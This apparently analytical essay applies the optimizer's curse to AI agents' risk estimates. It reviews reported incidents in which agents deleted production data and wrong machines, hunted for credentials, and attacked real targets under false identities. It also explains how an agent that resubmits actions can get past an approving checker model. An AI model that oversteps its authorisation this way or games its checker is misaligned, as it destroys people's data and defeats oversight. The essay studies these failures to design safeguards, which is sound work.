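Agents may behave differently in the test if they suspect that the machine isn't real, and many estimates will tie if agents give most actions round figures such as 1% or 5%. Cost is less of an obstacle. A hundred tasks with thirty actions each require 3,000 estimates, which would cost about $690 at the $0.23 that Kaddour and colleagues paid for an ordinary review.

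## Do recorded cases of agents exceeding their authorisation show this error?

Real incidents show much less about an agent's judgement than a controlled experiment would, because nobody knows the true risk of the action and there is seldom a record of what the agent estimated before it acted. A case fits the optimizer's curse only if it meets three conditions. The agent must have compared several actions or judged one against a limit. It must have estimated the risk, even as roughly as "this only affects the test copy". The estimate must also have been too low, by enough that a correct one would have led the agent to do something else.

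A case can pass this test even if selection didn't cause the error, because the agent may underestimate the risk of every action. Its estimates for the actions it rejected would help distinguish these explanations, but the published accounts of the incidents below don't include any.

### Anthropic's incident log

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes several examples adapted from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster,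 though that job could have belonged to someone else. In a third, the agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It may be overeager, meaning that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve.
- It may make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
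- An attacker may have hijacked it by planting instructions in something it read.
- It may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

Honest mistakes fit the curse best, because the agent believes its action is less harmful than it is. Suppose that nine in ten of the databases an agent comes across are shared, and that it tells shared databases from test copies correctly 95% of the time. It will take 14% of the databases for test copies. If it deletes all of these, about a third of its deletions will destroy shared data. When it mistakes a test copy for a shared database, it leaves the database alone and nobody logs an incident.

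Overeager actions fit the optimizer's curse only in part, because an agent can be wrong about what the user would approve while judging the harm correctly. The agent that searched for credentials seems to have been looking for one that worked, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it weighed the risk. The case would fit if the agent decided not to ask because the search looked harmless. Anthropic attributes three actual incidents to overeagerness. In one of them, an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, so the categories of overeagerness and misunderstanding overlap.

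The agent that tried to cancel a job did choose among candidates, but it ranked them by name, not by risk. If the user's job had already finished, some other job would still have had the closest name. Suppose each unrelated job has a 2% chance of having a name close enough for the agent to mistake it for the user's job. The chance of at least one such name is 18% with ten unrelated jobs on the cluster and 87% with a hundred. A close match is therefore weaker evidence that the agent has found the right job when the list is longer, for the same reason that a low risk estimate is weaker evidence of low risk when it is the lowest of many.

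The other two causes fit this error poorly. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions hasn't chosen the action for its low estimated risk, and neither has an agent that pursues its own goal regardless of the harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Raj reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. During a routine task, the agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the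 volume with a single command. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", the copy of the system used for testing, and that it hadn't checked. If that is true, the agent had a rough estimate of the harm, the estimate was far too low, and it probably led to the deletion. It is less clear whether the agent compared options, because it wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution, but not that it had considered either. If it thought of no other fix and didn't require the estimated harm to be below any limit, the guess was an ordinary error and selection had no part in it.

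Even if the agent compared several fixes, its mistake looks more like an overlooked hazard than noise, similar to the directory that a billing system reads from. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The agent probably wouldn't have discovered any of this by guessing again, but Railway's documentation did mention the backups.

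Searching for a token can also make an action more dangerous without any error in the risk estimate. Suppose that one token in ten gives full access to a system and that a tenth of the others allow the operation the agent wants. Then 19% of the tokens will work, and an agent that tries tokens until one works will end up with full access just over half the time.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it believed beforehand. Crane asked for it after the deletion, when the conversation already included the outcome. A language model can write a plausible account of a wrong guess whether it made that guess or never thought about staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself, and adds that the company eventually recovered the data. Anthropic distrusts even explanations that an agent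 gives before it acts, and hides them from the automated system that approves actions in Claude Code, because an agent could argue persuasively that a target was its own when it wasn't.

### Deleting the wrong machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two more cases. In the first, a user at OpenAI authorised the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In the second, a job couldn't read its files, so the agent searched hidden stores of credentials and copied some of the credentials to another machine without authorisation.

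OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding tasks to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, with the model assuming it may do anything that nobody has clearly prohibited. An agent that assumes this need not estimate the risk before it acts, so the case of the virtual machines may not show the optimizer's curse, which requires an estimate. But OpenAI published only short summaries of these cases, written by an automated monitor. The agent may instead have concluded that the three machines were the right ones under different names, which would be an honest mistake like the one about the cancelled job.

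OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent when it reasons at length.

Users reported similar losses after the model's release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one user posted a screenshot in which the agent admitted to mistakenly running tests that cleared a database. The investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his Mac, lost almost all his files to a deletion command. The screenshots don't show whether the agent had considered the risk.

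An agent may sometimes run a different command from the one whose risk it assessed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which generally means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things. If the name pointed to the wrong directory, the agent could have been right that the deletion it intended was safe. The error would then be in the command rather than in the choice between actions.

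### When better evidence doesn't change the action

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a contrast. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models internet access and a hard cybersecurity exercise, with the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

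AISI's main explanation is that the agents kept pursuing a difficult goal. Mistakes in the set-up had led some to believe they could solve the exercise only by going outside its scope, but others went outside it even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents believed they were still in a simulation, so at first a mistaken estimate of the harm remained a possible explanation.

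AISI (2026) followed up in October by investigating why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked just as often. When asked, it would agree that the attack was harmful and then proceed with it. This case fails the test because a correct estimate didn't change the model's choice.

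Mythos 5 also justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning". The decision to attack probably shaped this belief, because the model never made the opposite mistake and better evidence didn't change its behaviour. If the cause were selection among unbiased errors, as in the optimizer's curse, the model would sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one and stopped. The result still resembles the optimizer's curse, since the agent acts on a belief that makes its action look safer than it is.

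The behaviour also varied between models. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, although AISI found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests.

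In three earlier incidents, the people running the tests gave the models a false premise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models had been told that their exercises took place in a simulation with no internet access. If that premise led the models to underestimate the harm, the error was there before they chose any action.

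### What the records leave out

The broadest collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, and METR chose them as the most interesting examples after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much the company publishes rather than how its models behave.

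METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived the user, and 25 of the 44 cases involve both. The catalogue covers deliberate acts, so it leaves out honest mistakes, which are the cases most likely to fit the optimizer's curse. It shows that agents overstep in many ways, but a low count of misjudged risks in it would not be evidence that they are rare.

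No other collection gives a rate either. Anthropic has assembled 52 real overeager actions to test its approval system, but each was included because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. If an agent clears a shared cache and nobody misses the data, usually nobody reports it. Anthropic found its three security incidents only by going back over 141,006 test runs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone realising. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of that period, and METR's chief scientist said that the AI models helping with the analysis were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

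Records of harm can also make an agent's judgement look worse than it is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unsanctioned actions, each at an estimated risk of 0.5%. The estimate is right for 900 of them, but the other 100 carry a risk of 20%. The agent will cause harm about 25 times, and about 20 of those cases will come from the misjudged actions. About 80% of the incident reports will therefore involve a serious misjudgement, although the agent misjudged only 10% of its actions. The reports will also leave out about 80 of the 100 misjudged actions, because those did no harm.

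AISI's 10 runs come from a known total of 122, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading them as a failure rate for commercial products, because AISI had removed safeguards to see what the models could do. The article calls for a common format for reporting near misses that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. To show whether selection contributed, a report would also have to include the actions the agent considered and any risk estimates it made before acting.

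## Which safeguards reduce the error, and by how much?

A developer can guard against selection error without knowing whether it caused any particular incident. One safeguard, Bayesian shrinkage, requires a prior. Each of the others requires a second estimate of the risk, an accurate figure for the noise in the estimates, a shorter search or a long record of outcomes.

### Estimating the chosen action again

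In the earlier example, ten actions each carry a 1% risk, and the agent's lowest estimate is typically 0.17%, too low by a factor of 5.9. If the agent then makes a fresh estimate of the chosen action's risk, and that estimate is unbiased and its error is independent of the earlier ones, it will typically be 1%.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof. If the agent chose the log files, it did so because of its first estimates, which are unrelated to the error in the fresh estimate, so that error still averages zero. The same is true whichever action the agent chose, so the error also averages zero across all its choices.

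Discarding the first estimate and using only the fresh one removes the bias, while averaging the two reduces noise but keeps half the bias. The first estimate is too low by 1.54 standard deviations on average and the fresh one is unbiased, so their average is too low by 0.77 standard deviations, and the agent still understates the risk by a factor of 2.4.

A fresh estimate adds little work here, because the agent makes eleven estimates instead of ten. The drawback is greater when the estimates depend on limited data, since data kept for the second estimate can't improve the choice. Hu and Tang tested this in experiments with self-rewritten instructions. Under one rule, the system picked the best new version on half of the test items and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 items, the final instructions were 1.6 percentage points less accurate than when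 the system kept the top scorer, though the difference could be due to chance.

Cross-validation wastes less data because it splits the data in several ways and averages the results, so every item is used for both choosing and testing. Iyengar and colleagues explain that a few large splits make the result too pessimistic, while leaving out one item at a time means repeating the whole optimisation for every item. They propose a formula that calculates the bias and subtracts it. In a 40-dimensional investment problem, the formula was accurate enough to identify the best setting. However, it requires a known cost function and decision rule, which an agent estimating the risk of clearing a cache doesn't have.

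### Separate experience in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning has used the same remedy since 2010. In Q-learning, a program estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and it updates these estimates using the highest estimate in the situation that comes next. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this makes the values too high even if the errors average zero. If *n* actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

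ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

before any discounting of future rewards. With ten actions, that is 0.82ε. The program then uses the inflated value to update its estimates for earlier situations, so the error can accumulate. In one version of a simulated robot task, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* proposed learning two sets of estimates from separate experience, then using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In a roulette simulation where almost every one-dollar bet lost about five cents on average, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20 after 100,000 rounds of updates. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that the overestimate grows with the number of actions in ordinary Q-learning,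 but not in the double version.

Van Hasselt also proved that the second estimate can understate the best action's value, because the program may have picked a different action. If an agent chooses actions by their estimated risk, an unbiased fresh estimate will be right on average about the chosen action's risk, but another action may be safer.

### When both estimates make the same mistake

An agent that asks itself the same question twice, or asks a second copy of the same model, will tend to get the same mistakes, because both answers draw on the same training and the same files.

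Let *r* be the correlation between the errors in the first and second estimates of an action, and suppose both are equally noisy and normally distributed. The second error then equals *r* times the first, plus a remainder that is unrelated to the first and averages zero. Because the agent chose on the first estimates alone, the remainder still averages zero for the chosen action, so

bias of the fresh estimate = *r* × bias of the first estimate

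With *r* = 0.8, a bias of 1.54 standard deviations falls only to 1.23. Making more fresh estimates with the same model doesn't reduce it further, because each has the same average bias and so does their mean. The agent could instead make ten estimates of every action and choose on the averages. That takes a hundred estimates, and it also works poorly if they are highly correlated. This table shows how much the agent understates the risk in the example, where the factor is 5.9 without any remedy:

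| Figure the agent relies on | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh estimate alone | 1 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the first and fresh estimates | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Average of ten estimates for every action, made before choosing | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Here *r* covers only errors specific to one action. A mistake that lowers every estimate, like the one about the backup, lowers a fresh estimate by the same amount.

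Nobody seems to have measured *r* for agents' risk estimates, but figures exist for simpler judgements. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer in a set was correct. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If risk estimates were correlated to the same degree, a fresh estimate from the same model would remove between 7% and 50% of the selection bias, with the bias measured in powers of ten.

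Starting a new conversation avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own actions, but it doesn't give the model different knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Reviews by the same model were not significantly better in a new session than in the original one. Two new-session reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to exclude one run of doubtful origin and couldn't verify the other same-model records.

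Different models can also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. With a correlation of 0.56, a second estimate in the example would still understate the risk by a factor of 2.7. The errors of small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of leading models on the first dataset, but the small models were right 66% of the time, while the three leading models were right 92% of the time. A fresh estimate from a small model might therefore have little selection bias but still be too noisy to rely on.

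Adding more judges has the same limitation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel drawn from seven model families did no better than its best member. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families didn't make errors independent when every judge had the same prompt. Using different evidence may help more than changing the judge. For example, an agent that guessed the risk from the cache's name could base its new estimate on a list of the programs that have the cache open.

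### Counting uncertainty against an action

Instead of estimating again, an agent can compare actions by a cautious upper bound on their risk. In powers of ten,

cautious bound = estimate + *z* × noise

where *z* sets the degree of caution. With *z* = 1.64, the true risk of an action exceeds its bound 5% of the time if nothing has selected that action.

Suppose the agent estimates the risk of deleting the log files at 1%, with noise of 0.1 powers of ten, and the risk of clearing the cache at 0.3%, with noise of 0.5. If it compares the raw estimates, it clears the cache. If it compares the upper bounds, which are 1.5% for the log files and 2.0% for the cache, it deletes the log files. In the earlier example with ten quiet and ten noisy estimates of equally risky actions, the lowest estimate was a noisy one about 99% of the time. Picking the lowest bound instead reduces that to about 42%.

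Using the bound also makes the agent reject most of the dangerous shortcuts. If an agent considers ten shortcuts, each with a true risk of 5%, and accepts any with an estimated risk below 1%, it accepts at least one in 57% of tasks. If the bound has to be below 1%, this falls to about 1% of tasks. But the agent also rejects more safe actions. It would accept a shortcut with a true risk of 0.1% 64% of the time instead of 98%. Hu and Tang found a similar tradeoff when they kept new instructions only if a significance test favoured them. On a question-classification task, this reduced the improvement by 7.4 points with a smaller model and 12.3 with a larger one.

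Selection affects the bounds too. If ten actions are equally risky and their estimates are equally noisy, the margin is the same for all ten, so adding it doesn't change the agent's choice. The lowest of the ten bounds is at or above the true risk only if all ten are, which happens 0.95^10 ≈ 60% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the agent would need *z* = 2.57, which multiplies every estimate by about 19.

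Ben-Haim proposes a related rule, *robust-satisficing*, that doesn't require a probability distribution. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable outcome and picks the option whose estimate can be off by the most, relative to its uncertainty, with the outcome still acceptable. With a risk limit of 2%, the estimate for the log files could be off by 3.0 times its noise and the estimate for the cache by 1.65 times, so the decision-maker would pick the log files. With a limit below about 1.35%, the decision-maker would pick the cache, because the estimated risk for the log files would be so close to the limit that a small error could put the true risk over it.

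Both methods depend on the agent knowing how noisy its estimates are. If it believed the noise was a quarter of a power of ten when it was half a power of ten, it would accept one of the ten dangerous shortcuts in about 12% of tasks instead of 1%. A cautious bound may also be too low if the agent has overlooked a hazard. With noise of half a power of ten, the bound for emptying the billing system's directory is 0.66%, below the 1% risk of the other actions.

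### Searching less

The simplest way to reduce the bias is to consider fewer actions. But when the true risks differ, a shorter search also tends to make the chosen action more dangerous. Suppose shortcuts have a median risk of 5%, and the true risks and the errors in the agent's estimates each have a standard deviation of half a power of ten. With ten shortcuts, the agent's choice has a typical risk of 1.4% and a typical estimate of 0.41%. With three, the risk is 2.5% and the estimate 1.3%. The estimate is more accurate with three shortcuts, but if the agent must take one, it is safer choosing from ten. The shorter search helps if the agent rejects any shortcut with an estimated risk above 1% and asks the engineer when none passes, because it will ask more often.

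An experiment by Hu and Tang also suggests that a longer search can inflate the estimated gain without making the result worse. They ran GEPA, a tool that rewrites an AI program's instructions and returns the version that scores best on a reused test set. With the same budget, GEPA produced 91 versions when it scored them on 16 items, but only 9 when it used 256. The real gains on one task were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but GEPA's scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 items and understated it by 1.9 with 256. This difference in error reflects both the longer search and the smaller test set.

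In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits the search without shortening the list of candidate actions. It starts from a base distribution of actions that are acceptable on average, such as what experienced engineers do about a full disk. It then ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however wrong the estimates are.

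A quantilizer gives some protection against a hazard the agent hasn't noticed. Suppose that, of the ten actions, emptying the billing directory has a true risk of 20% and the other nine have a risk of 1% each. If engineers choose among them equally often, the average risk is 2.9%. A quantilizer with *q* = 50% picks at random from the five actions with the lowest estimates. It empties the directory one time in five, whereas an agent that always chose the lowest estimate would empty it every time. Its average risk is 4.8%, which is within the guaranteed limit of 5.8% (2.9% ÷ 0.5) but higher than the risk of imitating the engineers. With *q* = 10%, it would always empty the directory, because that would be the only action left to pick. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the agent fills it with its own untested ideas, they may already be dangerous on average.

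### Learning from recorded outcomes

A developer can recalibrate an agent's risk estimates by comparing its past estimates with what happened. If the agent took 5,000 actions that it estimated had about a 0.17% chance each of destroying needed data, and 50 of them did, the developer can replace 0.17% with 1%. This corrects for both selection and any bias the estimates had before selection, because the records cover the actions the agent chose. The developer doesn't need to know how much of the error came from each.

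The correction is valid only while the agent keeps working in the same way. If the agent later compares a hundred actions instead of ten, each with a true risk of 1%, its lowest estimate will typically be 0.06%. Multiplying that by the old factor of 5.9 gives 0.33%, a third of the true risk.

Rare harms also take a long time to measure. To rule out a risk of 1% with 95% confidence, an agent needs 299 similar actions in a row without harm. For a risk of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the true risk is 1%, 2,500 actions cause 25 harms on average, give or take 5, so even then the measured risk is uncertain by about a fifth. For a severe harm, such as deleting a company's only copy of its database, nobody would let an agent continue long enough to collect 25 cases. The developer could pool many kinds of deletion to get more data, but the average might then be wrong for the unusual ones.

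Consistency between repeated answers is a poor substitute for outcomes. Zhang and Martinez tried to infer how often models accepted wrong answers with a standard statistical method that treats repeated judgements as independent. The method's 95% intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Allowing for correlation between the judgements made the intervals much more reliable on the balanced set. Human labels for some of the items also improved estimates of the overall rate, but the labels didn't help to classify individual items when a model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, multiplying all an agent's risk estimates by six may correct their average but doesn't change their order.

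### Resubmitting until a checker approves

Many developers have a second model approve or reject an agent's actions. This check works less well if the agent can revise and resubmit rejected actions. Suppose every available shortcut is dangerous and the second model wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions. The agent has a 10% chance of getting a single submission approved, but if the verdicts are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten approved. When one is approved, the agent has selected an action that the second model misjudged, just as it would otherwise have selected the action with its own lowest risk estimate.

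If the agent submits the same action ten times without changing it, correlation between the checker's verdicts offers some protection. In the model that Zhang and Martinez use, the chance of approval falls from 65% with independent verdicts to about 26% with a correlation of 0.5, and to about 12% with a correlation of 0.93. Revising the action or giving a new explanation may get around this protection, because the checker is then judging something different and could make a new error.

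Fresh estimates have the same weakness when the agent uses them as a second test. In the earlier example of ten shortcuts that each have a 5% risk, 57% of searches find one estimated below 1%. If the agent also requires a fresh estimate below 1%, and tries the next shortcut whenever one fails, it will accept a shortcut in about 6% of tasks if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and in about 36% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

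*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when an imperfect checker selects among 32 attempts at a maths problem by a small language model. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. With a perfect checker, the selected answer was right 77.2% of the time, but this fell to 53.1% with 10% of the checker's verdicts reversed and to 28.7% with 30% reversed. Majority voting, which uses no checker, was right 45.5% of the time. Small error rates matter because wrong answers can greatly outnumber right ones. If two of the 32 attempts are right, a checker that reverses 10% of its verdicts approves, on average, 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

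A checker that looked only at the format of the answers was no more useful than one that reversed half its verdicts. Similarly, an agent's explanation could look thorough even if the action is unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe how, when one language model grades another, the grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates models less accurate than itself.

Repeated improvement against one test has the same effect. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best program it had already found and scored versions on the same 16 items. GEPA reported gains of 25.0 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In their other experiments, they scored the first and the current instructions on 64 items that the search had never used to choose between versions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points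 to 5.7, using about a tenth of the resources that the search took.

A developer could keep a second checker in reserve and use it once, on the agent's final proposed action. If the checker rejects the action, the agent has to stop or ask, because further attempts would let it search for an action that the checker wrongly approves. If the developer allows ten attempts and the checker's errors are independent across attempts, keeping the overall chance of a wrong approval to 10% requires a checker that approves only about 1% of dangerous actions.

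## Can a low self-estimated risk ever stand in for authorisation?

These safeguards improve the agent's risk estimate, but the estimate is still the agent's own. Suppose the agent wants to clear the shared cache, which nobody has authorised, and puts the risk of destroying needed data at 0.2%. It might conclude that the risk is too small to justify waking the engineer. The optimizer's curse suggests an argument against this:

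1. The agent chose the action partly because its estimated risk was low.
2. The estimate therefore probably understates the risk.
3. The agent can't reliably correct it, because it doesn't know how noisy its estimates are, how risky such actions usually are, or which hazards it has overlooked.
4. A low estimate therefore can't replace permission.

The premises have exceptions. An agent that considered only one action and had no risk limit to meet didn't select anything, and an agent with a long record of similar actions may be able to correct its estimate well. But even where all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow.

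### From a discount to a ban

The premises are reasons for the agent to raise its estimate, but the raised estimate can still be low. Suppose the agent wants to delete a temporary file that it created an hour ago, and estimates the risk at one in a million. If the true risk were a hundred times higher, it would still be only one in ten thousand, and few engineers would want a message about a risk that small.

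Whether the agent should ask depends on what is at stake and what asking costs. Let *p* be the corrected probability of harm, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *d* the share of harmful actions that the person would stop, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose other teams would lose 40 hours of work if the cached data were lost, a question takes five minutes of the engineer's time, and the engineer would stop every harmful action. The agent should then ask whenever the risk is above 0.21%. Its raw estimate of 0.2% is just below that, but the Bayesian correction in the earlier example raised an estimate of 0.2% to an expected risk of 1.4%. The agent should therefore ask, even without a ban. If the worst outcome were the loss of some log files that take ten minutes to restore, asking would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 50%.

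A ban makes more sense when the possible loss is very large. If a database has no backup and would take 10,000 hours to rebuild, the agent should ask unless the risk is below about one in 120,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, it would need a record of about 360,000 similar actions without harm. Hardly any agent will have such a record, so very little is lost by requiring agents to always ask.

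The case for a ban therefore also assumes that the harm is irreversible, that asking takes little effort, and that nobody else can check the estimate. If the engineer could see from past outcomes that the agent judges cache deletions accurately, the engineer could let it delete caches without asking. Without such a record, the engineer cannot tell whether an estimate of 0.2% comes from reading the cache's configuration or guessing from its name. A fixed limit then gives the most freedom to the agents that judge risk worst, because noisier estimates put dangerous actions under the limit more often.

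The agent also shouldn't be the only judge of whether these premises hold. Its belief that it can undo an action is another estimate, which may be too favourable for the same reasons as its estimate of the risk. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. A developer can avoid relying on such guesses by having the software confirm that a separate backup exists before allowing a deletion.

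### Never enough

One position is that an agent's own risk estimate can never replace authorisation, whatever the stakes. Permission is easier to verify than risk, since an engineer can look up whether anyone authorised an action but not how dangerous it was. Always requiring authorisation also covers hazards the agent has overlooked. And if the agent may make exceptions when the risk looks very low, it will make a disproportionate number of them in cases where it has underestimated the risk.

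However, an agent that followed this rule literally could not finish its work. The engineer asked for a completed build and didn't list the commands. To find out what went wrong, the agent has to read error messages, measure the free space and perhaps write a temporary file. If every such step needs separate permission, the engineer will face dozens of questions. If the original request covers these steps, someone, usually the agent, has to decide what else it covers.

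Selection can distort this judgement as well. Suppose the agent considers ten shortcuts, none of which the engineer would approve, and has a 5% chance of wrongly reading the request as covering each one. If these mistakes are independent, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one shortcut it thinks it may take. A rule that forbids unauthorised actions therefore still depends on the agent's judgement unless someone has made clear what is authorised.

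### Enough within limits set in advance

A principal can also decide beforehand where the agent may rely on its own risk estimates. The engineer might tell the agent that when the disk is full, it may delete any file in the build's temporary directory that is more than a week old, provided it estimates the risk of deleting that file at below 0.5%. The permission then comes from the engineer, and the estimate only determines which of those old files the agent deletes.

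This works best if the boundary doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Software can check a file's directory and age, but a limit such as "anything unimportant" would leave the agent to decide what it may delete. The developer can correct the estimates using the outcomes of earlier deletions in the same directory. The engineer should also limit the total risk, because two hundred deletions a month at 0.5% each would cause one loss a month on average, even if every estimate were right.

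Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses categories of this kind in its "auto mode", which replaces most requests for approval with automatic checks. Anthropic says the agent can read and search files without a check, and can also edit files inside the project because people can review those edits later. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to an automated check unless a specific rule already allows them. The categories depend on what an action can affect, not on the agent's own view of the risk.

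People don't always set sensible limits, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had set rules that let Claude Code run any shell command or any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to much the same thing. Such rules delegate a category of actions with almost no boundary. Auto mode ignores them and keeps the narrow ones.

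### Whose decision it is

Suppose the agent knows that clearing the cache carries a risk of exactly 0.1%. The data still belongs to other teams, and they might rather let the build wait an hour than take even that risk. On this view, the main issue is who has the right to decide, and an accurate estimate doesn't give the agent that right. People hold each other to the same standard. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking has done something wrong even if there was almost no chance of damaging it.

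Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, fit this view. None of them makes an exception for cases where the model's judgment is right. A model can advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. It must stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. It also may not act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to.

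Accuracy still matters alongside rights, because people often grant authority to those who have shown good judgement. A hospital, for example, may let an experienced nurse make decisions that a student has to refer to someone else. A good record can be a reason to give an agent more authority, even if it doesn't replace that authority. The engineer's approval may not be enough either, because the engineer might not be entitled to take risks with other teams' data.

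This position and the view that self-estimates are never enough lead to much the same behaviour today. They would differ over an agent whose estimates had proved accurate. The optimizer's curse would then be no reason to restrict the agent, but if the issue is who has the right to decide, it would still have to ask until somebody delegated the decision to it.

### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting for permission can also cause harm. Suppose the full disk holds a payments database that could become corrupted in the next ten minutes, and the engineer doesn't answer. The agent estimates a 30% risk of losing payment records if it waits and a 1% risk of losing equally valuable data if it clears the cache. Even if it has understated the second risk by a factor of ten, clearing the cache is safer. The agent therefore has good reason to act, and a strict ban on acting without permission would probably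 make things worse. If the risk of waiting were only 5%, the same tenfold error would mean that waiting was safer.

An agent that decides for itself what counts as an emergency will sometimes be wrong, and the more warnings it examines, the more likely it is to make at least one mistake. If it examines a hundred false warnings a night and has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each for an emergency, it will make at least one such mistake on about 63% of nights. The developer can define emergencies in advance, for example as a disk that is more than 99% full, and specify what the agent may do when one occurs. The agent can also look for a step that it can easily undo. If its own build is filling the disk, it can pause the build to give the engineer time to reply.

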